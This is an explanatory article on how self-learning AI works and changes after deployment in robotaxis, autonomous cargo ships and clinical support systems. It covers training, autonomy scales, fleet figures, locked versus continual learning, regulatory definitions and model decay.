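# Self-learning AI in autonomous cars, cargo ships and clinical support systems

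## How the three kinds of system work and where they are used

Self-learning AI is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Cars that drive themselves, ships that steer clear of other ships, and hospital programs that warn of a dangerous infection all use it to some degree. People worry about its safety because of a combination of factors: its behaviour can change as new data come in, engineers often cannot trace why it produced a particular output, a wrong output can kill someone, and very few people (sometimes nobody on the spot) can step in. Most systems in use in late 2026 fit only part of that description. Their makers train them in advance and release them in fixed versions, so their behaviour changes when the maker issues an update, not from one trip or patient to the next.

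### Neural networks and training

Most of these systems contain at least one neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces every negative number with zero):

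$$y = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are the network's parameters. The units form layers. Each layer takes in the outputs of the previous one, and the last layer outputs the answer, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian" and 0.04 for "cyclist". Networks that process camera images typically have millions of parameters.

At the start the parameters are random and the answers are worthless. Training corrects them with examples. People collect images and label them, the computer runs each image through the network, and a formula, the loss $L$, measures how far the answer lies from the label. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The computer moves each parameter a small step that way, where $\eta$ is the size of the step:

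$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

It repeats this over a huge number of examples until its answers are mostly right, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, recounts that computer vision used to depend on features that specialists designed by hand. On ImageNet, a standard test in which programs sort photographs into categories, the error rate was 26 percent with the older methods and is below 3 percent with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Handwritten rules fell short because no list can cover every case. A pedestrian, for example, may push a bicycle, carry a mattress, or show only one leg behind a parked van.

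The drawback is that an inspector cannot read the network's "rule" for pedestrians, because it exists only as millions of numbers and not as lines of code. Good performance in training also does not guarantee good performance in other conditions. The National Academies give the example of a racing drone whose controller was trained by trial and error. It beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but when the organisers changed the track slightly, human pilots beat it easily.

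### One decision in a robotaxi

Many robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Neural networks combine the data from these sensors, a process called sensor fusion, and produce a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist".

Another network takes the recent movement of each object and estimates where it will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The National Academies point out that physics alone can't predict these movements, because road users also follow social conventions. A planner then compares possible manoeuvres (brake hard, brake gently, steer left) by their risk of collision, their legality and the discomfort to passengers, and picks the one with the best score. Some makers write most of the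 planner by hand, while others train it. The car repeats this whole cycle many times a second.

An error early in this chain affects every later step. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception software switched back and forth between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. Each switch also made it harder to predict the pedestrian's path, because a bicycle riding along the lane moves very differently from a person crossing it.

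Errors can also arise when every frame is more or less right. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued a recall in November 2026 after one such collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there.

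Some makers replace most of the chain with one network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Tesla uses such an "end-to-end neural network" and trains it on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. This design avoids losing information between separately designed stages, but it may leave investigators without an intermediate list of objects to examine after a crash. In Tempe, investigators used this kind of record to determine what had gone wrong.

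Companies now also use simulation to supplement training data from human driving. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, launched a simulator in November 2026 that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, which it says equals about three years of road testing for one car with a safety driver. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the quarterly results of another Chinese robotaxi company, describes a similar method. Pony AI first trains its software in basic driving skills, then has it practise difficult traffic situations in simulation and uses the results to guide further training. The company argues that only this second stage can overcome the limits of human driving data and deal with rare dangerous situations. That may well be right, but it is a claim to investors, and the method makes the car's safety depend on how closely the simulated traffic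 resembles real traffic.

### One decision on a ship

A similar chain runs much more slowly at sea. A cargo ship heading north at 12 knots (12 nautical miles an hour) might detect by radar a vessel three miles further north and three miles to the east. Successive echoes show that the vessel is heading west at 12 knots. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, should confirm this. But many small boats carry no AIS transmitter, and crews can switch theirs off or enter wrong data. Cameras help fill the gap, with a neural network that searches the images for boats, buoys and other objects that radar may miss.

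The software then works out how close the two ships will come if neither of them turns. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of the other vessel relative to the cargo ship and $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity, the time $t$ until the closest approach and the distance $d$ at that moment are

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r} + t\,\mathbf{v}|$$

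Here $\mathbf{r} = (3, 3)$ miles and $\mathbf{v} = (-12, -12)$ knots, so $d$ is zero and $t$ is a quarter of an hour. The ships will collide in fifteen minutes if neither changes course or speed. Under the international collision regulations, when two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and should avoid passing in front. So the cargo ship turns to starboard, early and by enough for the other crew to notice, and passes behind.

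This arithmetic doesn't need machine learning, which is used mainly to recognise objects in camera images and, in some designs, to choose a manoeuvre among several vessels at once. The steering rules deal mostly with pairs of ships. In a crowded strait they leave a lot to good seamanship, which is hard to write down as rules for roughly the same reason that "pedestrian" is hard to define. But a fifteen-minute warning gives a person on the bridge or on shore time to check the manoeuvre, which nobody has in the robotaxi.

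### One decision in a hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and delays in treatment cause deaths. A sepsis alert system calculates a risk score from data in the patient's record, such as temperature, heart rate and laboratory results. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on a clinician's screen. The software only displays the alert, and the clinician examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or antibiotics.

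In *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues tested a model of this kind, which they built only to try out a monitoring scheme and not for clinical use. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Like a neural network, it gets its parameters from data. On 4,067 patients whose data they had kept out of the training, its first version flagged 72 percent of the cases of sepsis (a sensitivity of 0.723) and correctly did not flag 93 percent of the rest (a specificity of 0.933).

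At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 hospital patients had sepsis (an assumed share), the model would catch about 51 of them and miss 19. It would also raise about 62 false alarms, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong.

A version that the researchers retrained later in the same experiment had a sensitivity of 0.824 and a specificity of 0.856. On the imaginary ward, it would catch seven more cases and raise about 72 more false alarms. The two versions ranked patients by risk almost equally well. The chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it was 0.922 for the first version and 0.919 for the later one. Most of the difference therefore comes from where the cut-off falls among the scores. Data alone cannot settle where to set the cut-off, because someone has to make a medical judgement about how to weigh missed cases against wasted attention.

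An image reader works in much the same way but uses a scan instead of the record. Afdideh and colleagues also trained neural networks to mark the tumour in three-dimensional brain scans. In ordinary practice, a radiologist would check and correct the outline. How much correction it needs can depend on factors unrelated to the patient. The National Academies mention studies in which models lost accuracy on images from a different make of MRI scanner.

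### Scales of autonomy

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. What separates them is the job that remains for the human.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, may brake briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Drives, and handles the other of the two |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Watches the road all the time and corrects |
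| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Nothing; the driver's seat can be empty |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

Lane keeping and similar aids in ordinary new cars reach Level 2. According to the National Academies, Mercedes offered a Level 3 system in California and Nevada in 2025. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is Level 4. The levels don't measure learning, so a Level 4 car can run software that stays fixed for months, and a Level 1 system could in principle adjust itself on every trip.

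The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads (or waters), weather and speeds the maker designed the system for. The domain can shrink. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) covers the recalls that followed the ban. The order concerned freeways, so city streets stayed in the domain.

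This was Waymo's second withdrawal from freeways that year. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) describes an earlier halt of more than two months, which ended in late July. A letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, confirms a recall that Waymo filed in June because the software might allow a car to enter a closed freeway construction zone. The recall illustrates the trouble with a design domain, which is that a road crew can move its boundary overnight with a row of cones, and the car's sensors and software then have to detect the new boundary.

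For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, sets them out:

- Degree One: seafarers are on board, and automated systems support their decisions.
- Degree Two: people operate the ship from a remote location, with seafarers still available on board.
- Degree Three: people control the ship remotely, and there is no crew on board.
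- Degree Four: the ship's own systems determine what it does, without human direction.

Unlike the SAE levels, these degrees describe both where the people are and who makes the decisions. A Degree Three ship has no crew on board, but a person steers it from shore, possibly without any learned component. A crewless ship is therefore not necessarily autonomous, though news reports often confuse the two.

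Clinical software has no scale with the same standing, although the National Academies mention that researchers have proposed levels for surgical robots that resemble the ones for cars. Some clinical programs only display information, such as a risk score. Others recommend a diagnosis or treatment for a clinician to accept or reject. The most autonomous produce output that takes effect without a clinician's judgement. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2018, comes close to this. It examines photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes and returns either "refer to a specialist" or "test again later" without a clinician interpreting the picture. A specialist still treats the patient, but a patient who wrongly gets "test again later" may not see one for a year.

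### Deployment in late 2026

Of the three sectors, only road transport has large numbers of vehicles that carry the public with no human operator on board. Waymo has the largest US driverless fleet for which there is a firm figure. Its November recall covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The service had reached 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to the state data that Hubbard analyses.

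Waymo's cars drive with no one in the driver's seat, but they sometimes need help from the company's remote staff. In California, they stopped for this help 161,824 times between July and September, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret. The company announced in early December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that some of these miles may have had a human supervisor. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which was running in Austin and Dallas at that time, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over. In mid-November Texas listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles for driverless operation. Tesla's higher count doesn't show that it provides more driverless rides, because a registered car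 is not necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) makes clear.

In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. Baidu's Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres in total, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results. The figure of 30 cities isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 14, because it includes places where Baidu was still testing, such as London and Hong Kong.

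Cargo ships are well behind in autonomy. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland as a prominent project aiming for autonomy, but say that existing products and demonstrators still rely on a human operator as a safeguard. The IMO's first code for autonomous ships has applied to cargo vessels on a voluntary basis since July 2026, but Morgan expects conventional crewed ships to dominate for the foreseeable future.

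Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, reports that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to ships that people supervise or support from shore, with decision aids for the crew as an early step. Kei is a vice president at ABS, which inspects and classifies ships, and has no obvious reason to play down the technology. Neither he nor Morgan names a cargo ship in regular service with nobody aboard. Such ships may exist, but both writers would be unlikely to leave out a fleet of any size. For now, learned software on cargo ships mostly advises people or works under their supervision.

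Of the three kinds of system, clinical support systems have by far the most products and the least autonomy. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorized over 1,500 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, according to Afdideh and colleagues. This figure counts products since the first such approval in 1995, not how many hospitals use them or how often. Most of these products support a clinician's decision and leave the action to the clinician, though there are exceptions such as IDx-DR. Machine learning allows such devices to keep learning, but those on the market are generally locked after authorization, so their parameters stay as they were when the FDA assessed them until the manufacturer releases a new version.

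## What it means for a system to learn in operation

Waymo (2024) writes that its AI models "can learn and improve" with every mile its cars drive. This probably means that each car uploads records of its drives, engineers later use many such records to train new software, and the whole fleet then gets that software. People call this "self-learning", but they also use the term for a car that drives differently on Tuesday because of a close call on Monday. The risks differ, because in the first process somebody can test the new behaviour before the cars use it in traffic.

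### Four kinds of change

Training uses the update rule from the previous section, which in compact form is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on the data $D$. The rule is the same in a data centre and in a bedside device. Safety depends on who runs it, on which data, and whether anyone tests $\theta_{\text{new}}$ before the system uses it.

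An imaginary heart monitor has a single parameter, $\theta$, the heart rate it treats as normal, which starts at 80 beats a minute. It raises an alarm at 30 beats above $\theta$, initially 110. The loss for a reading $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, and its gradient is $\theta - x$. With a step size of 0.1, a reading of 100 changes $\theta$ to 80 − 0.1 × (80 − 100) = 82.

If the monitor contains a **locked model**, nobody runs the rule after release. The parameter stays at 80, and the same input always gives the same result. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026) point out that a locked model can still get worse over time when the patients or the clinical setting change. They present locking mainly as a way to prevent behaviour that nobody has evaluated.

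With **versioned learning**, the monitor stores the reading of 100 but keeps using 80. The manufacturer later runs the rule on thousands of stored readings, gets perhaps 81.4, tests the new version on data it kept out of training, and then releases or discards it. Burgon and colleagues call each such round a modification step. Typical triggers are a known change in the input, a drop in performance, a large stock of new data, or better technology. Every copy in use is locked between releases, so a product with a locked model can still take part in versioned learning.

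The sepsis experiment from the previous section shows how a gap between training and release lets developers reject a faulty model before it is used. Afdideh and colleagues retrained their model ten times, adding each new batch of data to the old ones, and deliberately corrupted a batch of 25,000 records for the last round. The retrained model caught only 43 percent of sepsis cases, and their checks rejected it, which in a hospital would have kept that version from reaching patients.

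**Continual learning in use** removes the gap. The monitor runs the rule itself as soon as the reading arrives, so the next patient gets an alarm limit of 112. After twenty consecutive readings of 100, the "normal" rate has risen to nearly 98 and the alarm goes off only at about 128. A ward full of feverish patients has made the monitor much less sensitive to fast heart rates without any engineer looking at the result.

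The last kind is **change without new parameters**. A program built on a large language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text) bases its answer on the question and any other text it receives, such as standing instructions, documents retrieved by a search, or notes from earlier cases, so changing that text changes the answers. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, call this context injection, distinguish it from parameter updates, and also consider how long a change lasts. Text supplied with a single request is gone afterwards, while a maintained collection of documents affects every later request. A random forest like the sepsis model does not take prompts, so this kind of change mainly concerns newer products.

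An outside supplier can cause a similar change. Many companies build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and maintains. When the supplier replaces that model, the product does get new parameters, but the company that built the product has trained nothing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model under its recruitment screening software with a newer one, and the accuracy changes significantly.

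| Kind | Who makes the change | On which data | Test before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | Nobody after release | None after release | Only before the release |
| Versioned learning | The developer, offline | Records collected in use, often with older data | Yes, on each new version |
| Continual learning in use | The running system | Whatever it meets | None, unless the design includes an automatic check |
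| Change without new parameters | A user, the software itself, or a supplier | Notes, documents, instructions, or the supplier's own training data | Varies; a new note can take effect at once |

### Hard cases

A robotaxi fleet whose logged data train the next release uses versioned learning, even if releases come every week. Its cars constantly adjust to their surroundings without changing their parameters, though this can look like continual learning. When a cyclist swerves, a car revises the predicted path within a fraction of a second by applying the same parameters to new sensor readings. A new map from the company that marks a lane as closed also changes the car's route without changing its parameters.

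Driver-assistance software that a maker trains on its customers' driving belongs in the same class as the robotaxi. Customers supply the examples, but their cars don't adapt to them individually. A car that set its following distance according to how its owner drove last week would be learning continually. Such a car isn't obviously more dangerous to the public. If many customers roll through stop signs and the maker's tests miss the effect on the new version, the same update spreads that behavior to every car, whereas a behavior that one car learns from its owner stays in that car.

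A ship's navigation system that retrains between voyages may use versioned or continual learning, depending on how the new model is released. If engineers on shore retrain the model, test it on recorded encounters with other vessels and then install it, the ship uses versioned learning. If the ship's own computer retrains overnight and uses the result at departure without a separate test and release, the ship is learning continually, though in large steps. Afdideh and colleagues concede in their taxonomy that the line between retraining and continual learning blurs when the updates are small and constrained to protect older abilities. A separate release step seems a firmer criterion than the size or frequency of the updates, because it gives someone the chance to reject an update. If each ship retrains separately, a company with ten sister ships would have ten different models after a few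 voyages, and a test on one would no longer cover the other nine.

An insulin pump that adjusts its dosing to one patient, within fixed limits, is continual learning in its most manageable form. Suppose that the pump delivers a background dose of $\theta$ units an hour and that the limits for this patient are 0.8 and 1.2. Every night it compares the day's glucose readings with the target, works out the gradient $g$, and updates the dose:

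$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1.2,\ \max(0.8,\ \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta g)\bigr)$$

If the dose starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.05 a day, it reaches 1.2 after four days and stops there. A change in the dose counts as learning only if the same readings would lead to a different dose next week. When a pump gives extra insulin at three o'clock because glucose is high then, it is following an unchanged rule.

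The limits are useful because the manufacturer can test the pump at 0.8, 1.2 and many points in between before selling it, which covers practically every setting this parameter can reach. But a dose within the limits can still be wrong. If a faulty sensor reads too high for four days, a patient who needs 1.0 ends up at 1.2, which is 4.8 extra units over a day. Someone has to decide, on medical grounds, whether the patient could tolerate that. The approach also works poorly for a neural network that reads camera images. A limit on each of several million weights reveals little about the output, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

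The clinical assistant that keeps notes from past cases is the hardest to classify. Such an assistant could be a language model with fixed parameters that writes a short note after each case and retrieves similar notes for the next one. If a high lactate value (a warning sign in sepsis) turns out to be a laboratory error, the model stores a note about the error. A week later, it could retrieve that note for a patient who really has sepsis and play down the patient's high lactate in its answer.

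Whether this model is locked depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the patient's record plus the retrieved notes, the same input gives the same output, apart from the random variation that many language models have by design. If the input is the record alone, the same record leads to different answers before and after the note. The second definition matters more to clinicians, who may see only the record and the answer. The assistant as a whole can therefore carry much of the risk of continual learning even though its parameters never change. One advantage over a network whose weights change is that a person can read the bad note and delete it.

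Sometimes a system's behaviour changes because another system it relies on was updated. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital where program A estimates each patient's risk before surgery and program C watches for deterioration afterwards. C sets tight alarm limits for patients whom A rates as high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to spare nurses unnecessary alarms. A's maker then releases an update, trained on more recent patients, that is more accurate for elderly people. A's ratings now mean something slightly different, so C may perform worse even though C itself has not changed. Individually, A uses versioned learning and C is locked, but their combined behaviour changed without anyone testing the two together.

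### Which kind each sector uses

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where devices on the market are generally locked, as the previous section noted. Afdideh and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that any later modification requires controlled validation, even within a scope that a regulator has approved in advance. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, also reported that the products the agency had cleared by then typically contained only locked algorithms. So after seven years of discussion about learning devices, apparently few learn on their own after sale.

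The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and insulin dosing is a natural place to look for them, since a pump can adapt a few parameters within limits. The FDA's paper notes that some limited kinds of clinical decision support are not medical devices under US law, so statements about authorized devices don't cover how that software changes.

For cars, the evidence is good but less direct, and company language can mislead. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's driving system as "constantly learning", and then sets out an assessment with twelve acceptance criteria that comes before any major step, including safety-relevant software updates. An assessment like this makes sense only if there is a finished version to assess. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), "continuous learning and improvement" refers to what the company's whole AI ecosystem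 makes possible, and that ecosystem is much wider than the computer in one car.

In an older example of this process, very heavy fog in one San Francisco neighbourhood caused a temporary problem for Waymo's cars. Waymo (2023) reports that engineers then ran the same scenario on a software version released shortly after the incident, and that this version could handle the fog. The company describes a new release and a test, and does not suggest that the cars learned to handle fog while driving.

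Other accounts fit the same pattern. According to Scale AI's summary of his remarks, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov lists "off-board infrastructure", which is used away from the car to train, deploy and evaluate models, as one of three main areas of technology behind a self-driving system. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes comparing planner versions with different weights side by side in simulation. Tesla's training on video of human driving and Pony AI's practice in simulation, which the previous section described, also look like versioned learning.

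These descriptions of how companies develop software don't rule out a small component that adjusts itself on the road, for example to correct for a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount. Still, a company with thousands of cars has a strong reason to keep their driving networks identical, because its accident statistics describe the whole fleet and would be hard to interpret if every car had its own parameters.

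Software on cargo ships probably follows the same pattern as software in cars and medical devices. This is mostly an inference from analogy, and a direct statement from a manufacturer would be much stronger evidence.

### Research on systems that learn while in use

The US Navy has looked into continual learning on ships, though for a different task. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, want software that tracks what happens on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships, and that adapts when conditions differ from those in training. In their prototype, each neural network has an active set of weights and a reserved set. The system replaces the reserved weights with the active ones only under three conditions:

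1. A human supervisor approves, or someone has switched off the requirement for approval.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has set the system to maximise performance.

This design puts a release step inside the running system. It is close to a fast form of versioned learning when human approval is switched on. Without that approval, the automatic test is the only check, so whether a bad change is released depends on how good the test is.

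That test is hard to apply during operation because nobody labels the incoming images, so the system can't measure how often it is right. Goodman and colleagues instead used "trust scores", such as the gap in confidence between the network's top two answers, and found that these scores rose and fell with accuracy in their experiments.

The experiments used small images of rotated digits. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees recognised all of the test digits at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 percent at 90 to 120. Retraining during operation kept accuracy up well beyond the original range when the rotation increased gradually, but made no significant difference when it increased quickly. This is discouraging, because an operator would most want the system to adapt when conditions change suddenly, though the test was very simple. The prototype was still far from use on a ship,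 and the planned next step was to test it on images that resemble the carriers' own camera views.

Driving models that adapt during use have the same problem with labels. One approach, test-time adaptation, lets the network keep adjusting some of its parameters to the images it meets, for example in snow, so that its own predictions become more decisive. The loss is then the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_i$:

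$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A prediction of 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "cyclist" has an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The update lowers entropy, so it pushes the network towards the second prediction whether or not the object is a pedestrian. This can help a network that is mostly right but unsure, but it can also make a wrong answer more confident. The method looks like a research topic for driving on public roads, and it would fit badly with a process like Waymo's, in which engineers assess a finished version before releasing it.

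In medicine, the most ambitious research concerns self-evolving clinical agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) surveys more than 300 studies, mostly on medical imaging. An agent here is a program, built around a language model, that carries out several steps by itself. It might read a CT scan, call a separate tool to outline a tumour, compare the result with last year's scan, and draft a report. A self-evolving agent would also learn from what happens to the patient afterwards, such as a biopsy that contradicts the report, and apply the lesson to later cases.

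Zhu and colleagues define self-evolution as improvement through interaction with the environment "rather than parameter growth alone". The definition does not specify how the agent retains what it learns. An agent can store lessons in a memory without changing its parameters, or learn continually by adjusting its weights on the ward. An agent that practises in a simulated hospital, or "clinical gym", and is fixed before it is used with patients does neither during use. Readers told that a clinical agent is "self-evolving" need to know which of these its developers mean.

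Zhu and colleagues are enthusiastic about clinical self-evolution, but they call it "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability". They sort agents into three levels of autonomy, from assistants whose every output a clinician confirms to agents that run a whole workflow and call a human only in exceptional cases. No current system, they write, fully reaches the top level. Like the SAE levels for cars, these levels don't measure learning, but an agent that still needs a clinician to confirm each report is a poor candidate for changing its own behaviour unsupervised.

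### Legal definitions

The FDA defines learning systems to determine when a changed device needs a new review, whereas the EU AI Act defines them to establish which software the law covers.

FDA documents use the word "adaptive" in at least two ways. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use, though its maker may update it manually. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined two-stage learning process. It first learns, for example from new cases in its training database, and is then updated when the new version goes into use. Burgon and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for models with distinct versions and place them between locked models and those that learn continuously. But the FDA's online glossary of digital health terms lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual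 machine learning.

A device that its maker retrains by hand once a year could count as locked with manual updates under the 2019 paper. Burgon and colleagues would call it adaptive, and it could pass for continual learning under the glossary, whose entry covers changes that go through a well-defined validation process. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that some commenters on the 2019 paper objected to its definitions of "locked" and "continuously adaptive". Neither the paper nor the glossary is binding, so the confusion has no direct legal effect, but it means that no one can tell from a product's label alone how the product changes.

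The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same inputs may give different results than before. They also explain that the word "may" means a system doesn't need this ability to meet the definition. A sepsis model can therefore be an AI system even if its parameters never change after deployment.

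The Commission's explanation is based on behaviour and doesn't mention parameters, so it probably covers the clinical assistant with its growing store of notes. The assistant may also count as learning under the FDA's glossary, which requires that neither the parameters nor the configuration of a locked model can be updated. Read strictly, though, this would mean that an otherwise fixed sepsis program isn't locked if the hospital can move the alert threshold. That seems too broad for a definition of learning, although CERRE gives a reason to care about such settings: a user who lowers a cut-off can change a system's risks without any new code or training data.

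*Recital 128* of the AI Act describes systems that continue to "learn" after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Such changes don't legally make the product a new system if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance. It is less clear whether the same applies when a vendor replaces the underlying foundation model. According to CERRE, this depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement or the exception for continuous learning covers it.

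## How learning after deployment can make a system worse

Retraining a model after its release can damage it, and some of the damage looks like improvement in the usual tests. The main argument for letting a system keep learning is that a model that stays the same also gets worse when its surroundings change. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives the example of Google's flu model, which estimated flu cases from web searches. It worked very well at first, but without updates it began to overestimate flu because people had changed how they searched. The roads, sea routes and hospitals where cars, ships and clinical systems operate change too.

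### How locked models decay

The best-known clinical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with static coefficients, so it was locked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

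This was much worse than Epic's own figures, but it doesn't prove that the model had decayed, because the study did not follow the model over time. Part of the gap also came from a disagreement about when sepsis begins. One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but relies on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that other tests of the same version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A locked model can evidently fail on its first day in a new hospital, before anything has changed.

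Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. This supports versioned learning, but Epic had also changed the type of model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the local data. The cut-off score that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and at those cut-offs only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

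Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how a model decayed at one hospital near Perth, Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, they trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then ran the locked model on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its AUC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 of the training period. But its estimate of total admissions, which the hospital's bed managers would need, went from nearly exact to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day.

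Both results are possible because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. The model still ranked sicker patients higher, but it had lost some of its calibration, so its probabilities matched actual admissions less closely. If a model is calibrated, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent chance of admission are admitted. Retraining every three or six months cut the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, with no clear difference between the two schedules, but the error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining also used all the older data, which may have obscured recent changes.

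Decay is common but not universal. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study that found it in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but warns against reading that figure as a forecast for any particular product. Retraining often reverses it. In *ReclAIm*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2025) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested them on images from a different period. For one network, the share of correct answers in one of the two classes fell by 41 percent, and further training brought every measure back to within about 2 percent of its starting value.

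### Forgetting

The update rule lowers the loss on whatever data it receives. If the new data contain no examples of an older condition, nothing in the calculation preserves the model's ability to handle it. Suppose a ship's camera network learns to pick out buoys among ice floes during a Baltic winter, then retrains for six months on images from the tropics. The weights that separated buoys from ice change to separate fishing boats from glare on the water. When the ship returns to the Baltic in December, the network may perform worse than it did the winter before, and its results in the tropics will not have shown the decline.

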